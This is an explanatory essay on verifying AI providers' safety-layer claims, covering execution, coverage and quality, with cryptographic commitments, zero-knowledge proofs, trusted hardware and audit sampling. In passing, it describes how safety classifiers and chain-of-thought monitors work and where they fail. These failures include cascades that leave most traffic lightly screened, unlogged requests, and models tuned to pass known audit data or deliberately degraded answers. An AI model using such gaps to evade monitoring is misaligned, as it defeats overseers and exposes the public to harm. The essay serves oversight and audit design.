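# Auditing AI safety layers without exposing prompts or internal reasoning

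## What an auditor has to check and what has to stay private

Companies that offer large AI models to the public usually add a safety layer: classifiers, rules, monitors and enforcement steps that block, alter, flag or escalate requests and outputs. The company, called the provider here, also makes claims about the model and its safety layer, for instance that a filter against weapons advice examines every message. An auditor is a party outside the provider who checks such claims, whether a regulator, a contracted assessor, a researcher or a user. Reading the provider's records would be the obvious way to check, but they contain users' messages, the reasoning the model generated before answering and the numbers it computed along the way, and there are good reasons for not giving any of that to an outsider. Researchers have therefore tried to test the claims by other means, including cryptography,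 special hardware, trial queries and statistics.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 requests a day. It states that version 7 of its classifier checks all of them, and it reports 2,000 blocked. What would an outsider need to see before believing these claims?

### One request through the safety layer

Suppose a user asks a question about growing bacteria. The system first checks the input, which usually takes little compute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fast classifier that detects only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a second model that sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

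Meanwhile, the main model has started work. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which providers often hide from users or show only as a summary. It also computes internal representations, such as activations, which are long lists of numbers that encode the prompt as the model processes it. OpenAI monitors both. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor Astra's activations and, when a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, pause the text streaming to the user until a separate check is complete. Another monitor checks the chain of thought and the model's actions for signs that the model is doing something the user didn't ask for. This monitor runs in parallel with the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

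An output check then examines the answer. In Anthropic's first production design, as *Exstill* (2026) summarises it, a classifier scored the answer piece by piece as it streamed out and halted it as soon as the score crossed a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look harmless without the question.

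The response to a flagged request depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers cover biology and cybersecurity among other topics, the company's apps send the request to a less capable model and notify the user. In the main programming interface, the request fails with a reason attached, unless the developer has opted for the weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* reported at the launch that Fable 5 instead gave degraded answers to requests about building frontier language models. The commentator mkotlikov pointed out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that users would not see this happen. They had no sure way to tell a deliberately degraded answer from one that was just weak until Anthropic switched to the ordinary fallback, a change recorded in its changelog dated two days after the card.

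Running a strong classifier on every request takes a lot of compute, so providers screen all traffic with a lighter one and send only the suspicious part to a second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2001 on detecting objects in images, where a first layer that needed little compute threw out most of the negatives. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage; for Google's Gemini, *Exstill* gives about 8%. The statement that "version 7 checks all requests" is therefore ambiguous even if it is honest. At a 10% rate, 900,000 of the day's requests would go through only the first screen.

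An auditor can learn little from the figure of 2,000 blocked requests alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Those rates would mean 500 or 3,800 flags per million requests, so a provider could invent any number in between and it would look ordinary.

### Three claims in one sentence

The provider's statement contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The execution claim is that version 7 of the safety layer ran on a given request and its decision took effect. The coverage claim is that the layer ran on every request and none is missing from the record. The quality claim, usually implied, is that the layer's decisions are right often enough, both in catching harm and in allowing legitimate use.

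Coverage can fail even when execution holds. If the record contains 990,000 requests and version 7 checked each of them, but another 10,000 came in through an old interface that bypasses the classifier, an auditor could examine every entry and find nothing wrong. Real coverage claims also depend on which interfaces are included. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. The longer system card excludes the Chat Completions interface, on the ground that Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. OpenAI disclosed this exception itself, so readers of the system card were not misled, but an auditor cannot check a claim about "all" inference until the provider defines what it includes.

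In the opposite case, the record is complete, with a million entries, but a fifth of the servers still run version 6. Coverage holds, but the execution claim is false for 200,000 requests. Execution also includes enforcement, which can fail even when the check runs. OpenAI explains that for certain requests without a lasting conversation identifier, the misalignment monitor runs and can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of a guard against instructions hidden in the material a model reads, describes a subtler failure. The documentation described a check on outputs, but the test data contained none, so the software ran the check on an echo of the input. A log line reading "output check completed" would have accurately recorded that the check ran, even though no output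 had been checked.

The version number matters because someone asking about a lab result could get quite different treatment depending on which version was live. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing.

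Finally, proof that version 7 ran on all million requests and that every block was enforced would not show how accurate the classifier is. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, a widely used open classifier, on a public set of toxic and harmless chats. Of the items it marked unsafe, 59% were unsafe, and it caught 54% of all the unsafe items. At those rates, 1,180 of the 2,000 blocks in the example would be correct, 820 would be refusals of harmless requests, and about 1,000 harmful requests would get through. The rates would not carry over exactly, since false alarms make up a larger share of blocks when harmful requests are rare.

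What counts as "right often enough" is also partly a choice. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's first biology classifier would frustrate legitimate users but launched it anyway, judging that misuse could be catastrophic. An auditor can measure how many harmless questions such a classifier blocks, but whether that is too many is a policy question.

### What has to stay private, and for whom

The user, the provider, the auditor and the public all have a stake in an audit. The public does not appear in the log but is harmed if a filter against weapons advice fails, so it wants the strictest check. Such a check could expose information that the user and the provider each want to keep private.

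Prompts need to stay private mainly to protect users. People ask models about illnesses, debts and divorces, and companies paste in unreleased code that may contain trade secrets. Some customers have an agreement under which the provider retains none of their data. OpenAI says it cannot always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation, because it honours these agreements. An auditor who arrives a month later may find that even the company no longer has the evidence.

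Keeping the chain of thought private mainly protects the provider. A competitor could use a model's written reasoning to train a copy, which is called distillation, and Anthropic runs a classifier on Fable 5 to detect attempts. Exposing the reasoning could also make a system easier to attack. OpenAI gave its own red-teamers, people and programs that attack a system to find its weak points, access to Astra's chain of thought and to the internal safeguard policies, and reports that this made weaknesses considerably easier to find. Outsiders with the same access would gain the same advantage. The user's privacy is also at risk, because a model tends to restate the question while it reasons.

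These interests overlap most in internal representations. The model computes them from the prompt, so they carry traces of what the user wrote. They also reflect how the model works, which the provider regards as its property. Where a classifier monitors activations, disclosing them would also show an attacker what triggers it.

Some details of the safety layer, such as its exact rules and thresholds, are also secret. OpenAI's system card describes its safeguards by summarising an internal report that the company withholds, partly because attackers could use it. That reason is fair but also convenient, because the same secrecy would hide a classifier that nobody had switched on, and an outsider could not tell the difference from what the provider publishes.

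### "Accountable Algorithms" and the proof that a rule was followed

The problem predates chatbots. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) considers software that governments and companies use to pick tax returns for audit, approve loans or run a visa lottery. It argues that publishing the source code, which legal scholars often meant when they called for transparency, is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A tax office that published its selection rule would teach evaders how to avoid selection. A taxpayer who had read the rule would still not know whether the office had applied it in her case or had singled her out on a whim.

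They aimed instead at what they called procedural regularity, meaning that decisions are made under an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case. The authority fixes its rule in sealed form before it sees any cases. For each decision, it then publishes sealed versions of the input and the outcome, with a mathematical proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed input, gives the sealed outcome. Swapped software, a failed execution claim in the terms used above, was a documented problem at the time. American voting machines needed certified software, but in many cases officials had run newer, uncertified versions because they wanted a fix or a feature.

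Kroll and colleagues also insisted that designers build accountability in from the start, because tools added to a finished system are much weaker. Their scheme needs only a few cryptographic parts, and later work on AI systems introduced more.

### The tools in plain terms

A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a file of any size. The common function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. If the provider publishes the hash of version 7, anyone who later obtains the file can confirm that it is the same one. But a hash does not reliably hide its input, because an outsider who suspects that a prompt reads "am I pregnant" can hash those words and compare the two hashes.

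A commitment closes that gap by mixing a random value into the data before hashing. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope, because nobody can see inside and the person who sealed it cannot swap the contents. To open it, the owner reveals the data and the random value, and anyone can check that they match the commitment. A dishonest owner can still seal nonsense or refuse to open the envelope later. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the contents.

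A Merkle tree gives a whole day's log a single hash, just as hashing does for one file. The provider hashes each of the 1,000,000 entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To show that a particular entry is in the log, the provider needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because 20 levels of pairing can cover 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes, however large the entries are. The root commits the provider to what went into the log, but it can't be used to detect requests that were never logged.

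A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed a given text and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the text is true, but it prevents the signer from later denying having signed it. A receipt is a signed record that links one request, in committed form, to the safety layer's version and its decision. A user who keeps her receipt can later ask for proof that it is in the day's Merkle tree.

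A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, A is a commitment to the policy, B to the input and C to the outcome, and the proof shows that the committed policy, applied to the committed input, gives the committed outcome. In the example, A would commit to version 7, B to the prompt and C to the decision "allow". The auditor sees the three commitments and the proof, and can check that the decision follows from the policy and the prompt without trusting the provider. Someone still has to confirm that B commits to the prompt the user sent, and the user is well placed to do it. Kroll and colleagues warned that such methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a modern classifier requires a very large computation.

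Hardware offers a cheaper route that asks for more trust. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area inside a computer; RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that it keeps data encrypted in memory and protects the data and code even if someone has compromised the operating system. Through remote attestation, the hardware reports to outsiders what is running inside. Jin and colleagues set out the steps. When a program loads, the hardware records its hash, called the measurement. The program hashes the request and the response together, and the platform signs both values with a protected key. A verifier then makes three comparisons:

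- the signature against the key that the platform's maker or operator publishes,
- the measurement against the hash of the code that is supposed to be running,
- the remaining hash against the request and response in hand.

The verifier therefore has to trust a chip maker such as Intel or a cloud company such as Amazon instead of the provider. The verifier also needs the program's code, or the word of someone who has examined it, to know which measurement to expect.

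Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted. A user could send an encrypted prompt, and a classifier could score it without the provider ever seeing the words. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) noted in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that the technique takes heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. The score is also encrypted, so if only the user holds the key, the provider cannot read the score its safety layer is supposed to act on.

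With differential privacy, the provider adds random noise to a published statistic so that any given result is almost as likely with one person's data included as without it. Formally, the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose the provider publishes a count of 2,000 blocked requests with ε = 0.5. If no user can account for more than one block, the usual method shifts the count by about 2 on average. If a single user might account for 50, the average shift grows to about 100. The noise protects users' privacy but doesn't show that the provider started from the true count.

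### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues introduced terms for describing how such tools can be combined. They call a system structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces predetermined standards about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with that information. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a suitcase without revealing its contents.

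Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, and the provider's log needs all of them. Input privacy keeps the prompts from the auditor while the check runs. Output privacy prevents anyone from using the published result, such as a count of blocks for one small customer, to infer what that customer asked. Input verification establishes that the million entries came from real users, not from the provider. Output verification establishes that version 7 produced the decisions. Flow governance settles who may change these arrangements, so that the provider cannot quietly narrow them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and verification are in tension.

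They also explain why the traditional remedy, a trusted inspector, falls short. The information an inspector needs tends to come with information she doesn't. A driver's licence shows a doorman a home address when he needs only an age. Similarly, a safety log shows an auditor the prompt when she needs only proof that a check took place. Letting one inspector see everything keeps the material from everyone else, but it creates another party who could misuse it and who then needs watching. Once the inspector has a copy, no technical measure fully controls what happens to it.

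### Does proof replace scrutiny?

The main worry about verification without disclosure is that a provider with a million valid proofs will look thoroughly audited even if no outsider has read its rules or a single blocked prompt. Parts of this worry are justified. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that a consistently applied rule may be a bad rule. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, answered them that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety, because a malicious developer could run the guardrail faithfully while working to defeat it.

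The reply is that auditors would otherwise seldom get full disclosure, and would more often have only the provider's word. Even full disclosure of the rules would not show whether the provider had applied them yesterday, which was the taxpayer's complaint. Sealed evidence also remains available, because a court can order the provider to open a commitment, and the provider cannot then substitute an altered version of the file.

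In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas describes a routine in which a supervisor picks one recent case and asks the firm to reconstruct it within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The reconstruction covers the input, the output, the version in force, any human review and what changed afterwards. Bouzoukas imagines a firm that can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart but cannot say why its software gave a safety complaint low priority. Sensitive details can be redacted or placed under controlled access, provided that a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. Commitments made on the day of the case would make the reconstructed record much harder to fake.

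This seems to answer the objection for the execution and coverage claims, which reading the rules would not have settled either. The objection still holds for the quality claim, because someone outside the company has to test the classifier or review real decisions, under whatever protection the users are owed. Reviewing decisions means opening some of the 2,000 blocked requests and some of the 998,000 that passed, where it is much harder to know which ones to check.

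## What theory says can be proved without disclosure

The execution claim is the easiest of the provider's three claims to express mathematically because it concerns one request at a time. The starting point is Kroll and colleagues' scheme, applied here to a prompt that version 7 of the classifier allowed.

### The execution claim as a relation

Let W stand for the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training), p for the prompt and d for the decision. The provider commits to W using a random value r₁, which gives the commitment A. The user's software commits to p using another random value r₂, which gives B. The auditor sees only A, B and d. The provider has to show that it holds values of W, p, r₁ and r₂ for which three equations are true:

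- A = Commit(W, r₁)
- B = Commit(p, r₂)
- d = f(W, p)

Here f is the publicly known procedure for running a classifier with given weights on a given prompt. The commitments tie the last equation to this classifier and this prompt. Without them, the equation would be worthless, since the provider could easily find some weights and some prompt that give "allow".

A proof system for such a relation needs completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines these properties for audits of AI models. Completeness means that an honest provider whose values satisfy the equations can always convince the auditor.

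Soundness means that a provider cannot convince the auditor of a false statement, except with a negligible chance. Luck and colleagues use a stronger form, knowledge soundness, under which an accepted proof implies that the provider has suitable values. The difference matters because some commitments hide their contents so perfectly that, in principle, they could open to any content. Suitable weights then exist whatever A is, but nobody with realistic computing power can find a second opening, so the proof has to be about what the provider knows. The formal definition requires an efficient procedure, called an extractor, that could recover the values from any prover who succeeds.

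An exchange is zero knowledge if someone who knows only A, B and d could fabricate a record of it that looks just like a real one. A real record then can't contain anything about the prompt. The possibility of fabrication doesn't undermine soundness, because the fabricator picks the auditor's questions in advance, which a real provider can't do.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains how to put a computation into a form that a proof system can handle. The provider rewrites it as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Some functions don't fit this form, such as the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The provider lists their inputs and outputs in a table, and the proof shows that each input-output pair in the computation appears there.

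Even rounding takes some care to prove. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proves that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, by requiring that 2a + c = 2cb + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c. For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39 and r must be less than 10. If b = 3, r is 9, which is allowed. If b = 4, r would have to be −1, so the provider can't prove that the answer is 4.

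The proof therefore concerns a whole-number version of the classifier. If the live service runs an ordinary version with decimal fractions, one version could block a prompt that scores very close to the threshold while the other allows it. To rule this out, the provider has to use the same arithmetic in both.

The auditor also has to trust the setup of the proof system. Some systems start from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could later prove false statements. To prevent this, many parties usually generate the numbers jointly, which is safe as long as at least one party is honest and destroys its share. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use an existing public setup with more than 75 participants, and they also describe an alternative that needs no such setup.

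### Commit, decide, log, prove

To cover a day's traffic, the provider, the users and the auditor have to act in a fixed order.

1. **Commit.** Before the day starts, the provider publishes A with the label "version 7". For each request, the user's software picks r₂, computes B, and sends the provider the prompt along with r₂.
2. **Decide.** The provider runs the classifier on the prompt, obtains d and acts on it.
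3. **Log.** The provider adds A, B, d and the time to its log and gives the user a signed receipt with the same contents. At the end of the day it publishes the Merkle root of the log.
4. **Prove.** The auditor picks entries. For each one, the provider supplies the 20 or so hashes that link it to the root, and a zero-knowledge proof that the three equations hold.

The provider can't choose a convenient classifier after seeing a request, because A comes first. It also can't alter entries once the auditor has picked them, because the root comes before that choice.

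The provider can delay the computationally intensive step of generating the proof, but it has to keep the prompt and r₂ until then. If a customer's agreement forbids the provider to retain their data, the provider would have to produce a proof immediately or leave the requests unproved.

The proof doesn't cover enforcement, although the user can compare what she received with her receipt. It also doesn't show that the classifier behind A is the one the provider publicly described as version 7. Someone has to open the commitment or test the classifier's behaviour to check that.

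A third gap is that a proof of correct execution doesn't show that the prompts came from real users. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish proof that a program ran on a given input from assurance about the input itself. For a program that fetches a weather report, suitable tools can show which website the report came from, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a provider could fill its log with harmless prompts of its own and still produce a valid proof for every decision. Tying an entry to a real request requires evidence from the user's side, such as a signature from the user's device.

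### Designs for other secret processes

Researchers developed much of this theory for secrets unrelated to chatbots. In 2016, American law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data on 57,392 accounts. Many such requests rely on court orders that judges have sealed to keep suspects from finding out. As a result, the public can't tell whether agencies stay within their orders. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a public ledger to address this problem. Participants can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can delete them.

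When a judge issues an order, she posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order, for instance that both name the same email address. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

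To produce statistics, each judge splits her figures into twelve shares, one for each regional appeals court, so that any eleven shares reveal nothing. The courts then compute the national total together without seeing any individual judge's numbers.

This design shows that the parts can work together, though on a much easier problem than a safety layer. The proofs compared short texts of at most 1,232 bytes, and each still took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to produce. The tests ran on a single computer with simulated participants.

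Another design lets outsiders check a rule that stays secret. Services that detect child abuse images compare users' pictures with a list of hashes of known images. Newer cryptographic methods can make this comparison without showing users the list or showing the service any picture that doesn't match. Apple proposed such a system in 2021 and met heavy criticism, partly because users would have no way of knowing what else was on the list. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes protocols for three public checks: certification that outside child safety groups approve the list, proof that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and eventual notice to users whose pictures matched by mistake. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation in encrypted services, the certification uses a threshold signature, which is valid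 only if enough of the groups sign.

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) proposes a simpler arrangement. The holder of the database publishes its Merkle root, every query carries a link to that root and fails if the database has changed, and a third party inspects the contents. The paper acknowledges legal barriers to the inspection, since the contents are illegal images.

A provider could use the second of Scheffler and colleagues' checks on any part of its safety layer that is a plain list. For example, it could prove that "mifepristone" is not among its blocked terms while keeping the rest of the list secret. A neural classifier has no list to search, so the provider could prove only what the classifier outputs for particular prompts. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

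ZKAUDIT, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, is the most general of these designs and the only one for neural networks. The model's developer first publishes commitments to the training data and the final weights, with proofs that training on that data produced those weights. A user can then propose an audit function F, which may be any computation on the data and weights. The developer runs F in private and releases only the result, with a proof that it is correct. F might check whether a copyrighted work was in the training data, or whether a social network's recommendation system was suppressing certain posts.

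The alternatives considered were unattractive. Rerunning the training would mean releasing the data and weights. Using a trusted third party would require both sides to agree on one and give it access to trade secrets. Joint computation by parties that may cheat could require them to exchange up to 5 petabytes of data for a network of only eight layers.

ZKAUDIT worked on image classifiers and a small recommendation model. It hides the weights but reveals the architecture, much as f is public in the relation above. It also doesn't protect against a developer who manipulates the training data, which matters a lot when an auditor wants to certify quality.

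### Inclusion and coverage

A Merkle root can't reveal requests that were never logged. A provider that leaves out 10,000 of its 1,000,000 requests can still prove that each of the other 990,000 is in the log, so these inclusion proofs can't show that the log covers every request. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technical means alone can make a log match events in the world. They rely instead on each event involving two parties. If an agency sends a company a request that the agency never logged, the company can tell the judge.

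In a chatbot service, the other side is the user, who holds a receipt. Even if few users check their receipts, a provider that drops many requests is likely to drop one from a user who does. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a user who checks. If the provider drops 10,000 requests at random, about 10 of them will come from such users, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 22,000.

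This works only if everyone sees the same root. Otherwise, the provider could show each user a log that contains that user's entry and show the auditor a different log. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) designed a private check for harmful links and files on users' devices, and included Merkle inclusion proofs for consistency and auditability.

The calculation assumes that the missing requests are spread evenly. If all 10,000 came from one business customer on an old interface that issues no receipts, there might be nobody to complain. Someone who wants weapons advice and finds a way around the filter won't complain either, and this is the case the public cares about most. Frankle and colleagues concede that their own system has the same weakness, since the agency and the company can collude and both post nothing. They leave that case to the courts, where a judge can ask for the documentation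 when the data is presented as evidence.

An independent count of requests can reveal missing log entries without relying on users to complain. If a device outside the provider's control counts 1,000,000 requests and the log has 990,000 entries, the auditor knows that 10,000 are missing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes all the network traffic of an AI cluster. The cluster's owner keeps a table that links inputs, outputs and hashes. A verification facility can later recompute part of the work and check that it gives the same hash.

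Each hash can cover any amount of traffic. Covering less traffic per hash means storing more hashes but recomputing less to check each one. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean recomputing that month's traffic.

Such a device records network frames, so someone still has to work out which frames make up one request. It also records only the traffic on cables that run through it, so the auditor needs some assurance that there are no other cables.

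### How many requests to check

Proving every decision would be very expensive, so an auditor will usually check a random sample. Let s be the share of requests on which the provider skipped version 7. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − s, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − s)^n. The chance of finding at least one skipped request is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^n

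In the running example, suppose the provider skips 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day. The chance that 300 checks find no skipped request is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor finds at least one with about 95% probability. If the provider skips only 0.1%, or 1,000 a day, 300 checks find one only about 26% of the time, and the auditor needs 2,995 checks to get back to 95%. For 95% probability, the number of checks she needs is about 3 divided by the smallest share of skipped requests she wants to catch.

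The number of checks needed hardly depends on total volume, so the same 2,995 would be enough for a service with a billion requests a day. But sampling is impractical for finding rare, targeted exceptions. To have a 95% chance of finding a single skipped request among 1,000,000, the auditor would have to check 950,000 of them.

After 300 checks without a failure, the auditor can say only, with 95% confidence, that the provider skipped no more than about 1% of requests, which could still be nearly 10,000 a day. If she runs 300 checks a day for ten days without a failure, and the provider's behaviour stays the same, the 3,000 checks lower that limit to about 0.1%.

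The formula holds only if every request has the same chance of selection. If the auditor draws from the provider's log, she cannot select requests that the provider never logged, however large n is. She should instead draw from an independent record, such as the request numbers assigned by an outside counter, and count any number without a log entry as a failure.

The auditor must also control the random choice, and the provider must not be able to predict that choice before publishing the root. A provider that knew the 300 requests in advance could run version 7 on only those. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently under test conditions. They also describe IMMACULATE, a design in which the provider proves a random sample of its model's computations and ties the rest to a chain of hashes. The amount of computation required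 then depends on the sampling rate, and the auditor gets a statistical guarantee instead of certainty.

There is a case for restricting how the auditor chooses her sample too. ZKAUDIT takes the order of the training data from a public source of timestamped random bits. If the auditor had to use a similar source to choose her sample, outsiders could confirm that it was random and that she had not targeted a particular user.

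### What a verdict gives away

Zero knowledge limits what a proof reveals beyond the statement it proves, but not what the statement itself reveals. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that their verifier learns nothing about the data and weights except the output of the audit function. If the user may choose any function, that output can reveal a lot about them.

One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average. Twenty answers can distinguish 2^20 possibilities, or 1,048,576. Suppose an auditor knows that a user's prompt is on a list of a million candidates. If she is free to choose the tests, she can ask whether the prompt is in the first half of the list, then keep halving what remains. After 20 answers she has the prompt, even if every proof was perfectly zero-knowledge.

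An audit therefore needs a limit on queries. Ten answers of this kind would leave about 977 of the million candidates. Each prompt needs one limit shared by all auditors, because two auditors with ten answers each could combine them.

Counting the answers isn't enough, though, because a single answer, such as whether a prompt mentions a pregnancy, can reveal what the user wanted to hide. Rare answers also rule out more candidates than common ones. If 2,000 of the million candidates would trigger the classifier, learning that it returned "block" rules out the other 998,000. It is safer to settle the permitted tests before the auditor sees any entries, and to apply the same tests to a random sample instead of letting her tailor them to one person.

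The provider can also release less by sealing its decisions. In the relation above, the decision d is public, so anyone who can link an entry to a user learns whether the classifier blocked her. Kroll and colleagues sealed the outcome as well as the input. If the provider did the same, it could prove the total number of blocks in the sample without disclosing individual decisions. For 300 requests, that total has 301 possible values and carries at most a little over 8 bits of information, while 300 separate decisions could carry up to 300 bits.

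Some information leaks even when an auditor asks nothing. Frankle and colleagues point out that their proofs reveal the length of the hidden text unless the prover pads it to a standard size. They also worry that in a quiet district, a criminal group could be alerted just by seeing that a certain judge has posted an order. A safety log has a similar problem if it shows that a small company's only user made a request at three in the morning and that the classifier blocked it.

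### Audit data that the provider has already seen

Auditors can use the same kind of proof to check the quality claim. Instead of proving that d = f(W, p), the provider proves that the classifier behind A gives the right answer on, say, 99% of a set of test prompts. Even a sound proof establishes accuracy only on those test prompts, while the auditor wants to know how accurate the classifier will be on prompts that users send in the future.

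Luck and colleagues showed how much a model's audit results can differ from its results on other data when a dishonest provider knows the audit data before committing to a model. They used decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions, and six standard datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. The audit sets had 1,000 cases each, or 500 for the smallest dataset. In one example, the model scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh cases from the same source, well below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. In tests of fairness between the sexes, models showed almost no gap on the audit data and close to the largest possible gap on other cases. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data regularly failed to flag a problem.

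The cryptography worked in these experiments. The proofs were valid, and the committed model was the one in use. The mistake was assuming that a result on the audit data would carry over to deployment.

Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these had no protection. The other three were not specified in enough detail to be sure, but the papers describing them suggest using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. The remaining three schemes resisted the attack, though their guarantees cover only the data checked. A proof that a safety layer is highly accurate on a public benchmark of harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence, because any provider could have seen the benchmark beforehand. The possible gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on other prompts is still an open question for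 language-model classifiers, and Luck and colleagues report only preliminary results for neural networks.

Their remedy is to have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random, independently of the model and its training data. The provider then proves its score on those cases. They call this commit-sample-prove, and they prove that it works even when the provider is dishonest, within a margin that depends on the sample size.

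Suppose the provider claims an error rate of at most t. The auditor draws n cases, allows a margin δ, and passes the model if its error rate on those cases is at most t + δ. The probability of failing a model that meets the claim is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and so is the probability of passing a model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, that bound is below 1 in 1,000. If the claim is 5%, the model passes with up to 7% errors in the sample, and the auditor can then conclude that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin to 1 point lowers that limit to 7%, but keeping the same probability bound then takes 40,000 cases.

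An overall error rate, however, is a poor measure for a safety classifier. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that allows everything is wrong 0.1% of the time and would pass this audit. The auditor has to sample harmful and harmless prompts separately and set an error limit for each.

The remedy works for accuracy and some measures of fairness, but not for proofs about how a developer trained a model, because the developer chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in the dataset could sign their own record to stop a developer from duplicating or inventing records, but they leave the details to future work.

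The auditor needs a continuing supply of new test cases. The provider sees the cases during the proof, so the auditor can't safely reuse them, and each retrained classifier needs a new commitment and a new sample. Real traffic would represent users best, but someone would have to read the prompts to decide which were harmful. If the auditor writes the prompts herself, no user loses privacy, but the guarantee then holds only for the kind of prompts she writes, which may differ from what users and attackers send.

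## Measured costs of proofs and of computation on encrypted text

An auditor who samples a day's log needs a proof for each request she picks, and each proof must cover every step of a neural classifier. A classifier with a billion weights does about a trillion multiplications on a prompt of a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Proofs of this size have become feasible since Kroll and colleagues wrote in 2017, but the fastest still take at least 40 times as long as running the model.

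### From a transformer to a provable statement

Chatbots and many of the classifiers that guard them are transformers. A transformer passes the activations for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies activations by large weight matrices, and between these multiplications it applies a few functions that aren't sums or products, such as the softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a recent proof system for transformers.

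The provider first commits to the weights. The proof later needs a random mixture of all the weights in a matrix, and the auditor has to check that mixture without having the weights. An ordinary hash would fix the weights but wouldn't allow this check, so Sable expands them with an error-correcting code before putting them in a Merkle tree. If two sets of weights differ in even a single number, their encodings differ in many places, so the auditor only has to check a limited number of random places.

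Next come the matrix products. Suppose a layer multiplies activations X by weights W to get Y, and each entry of Y is a sum of 4,096 products. The auditor doesn't check the entries one by one. She picks random factors and combines all the entries into a single number, which has to equal

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Here the u's are a random mixture of the activations and the v's a random mixture of the weights.

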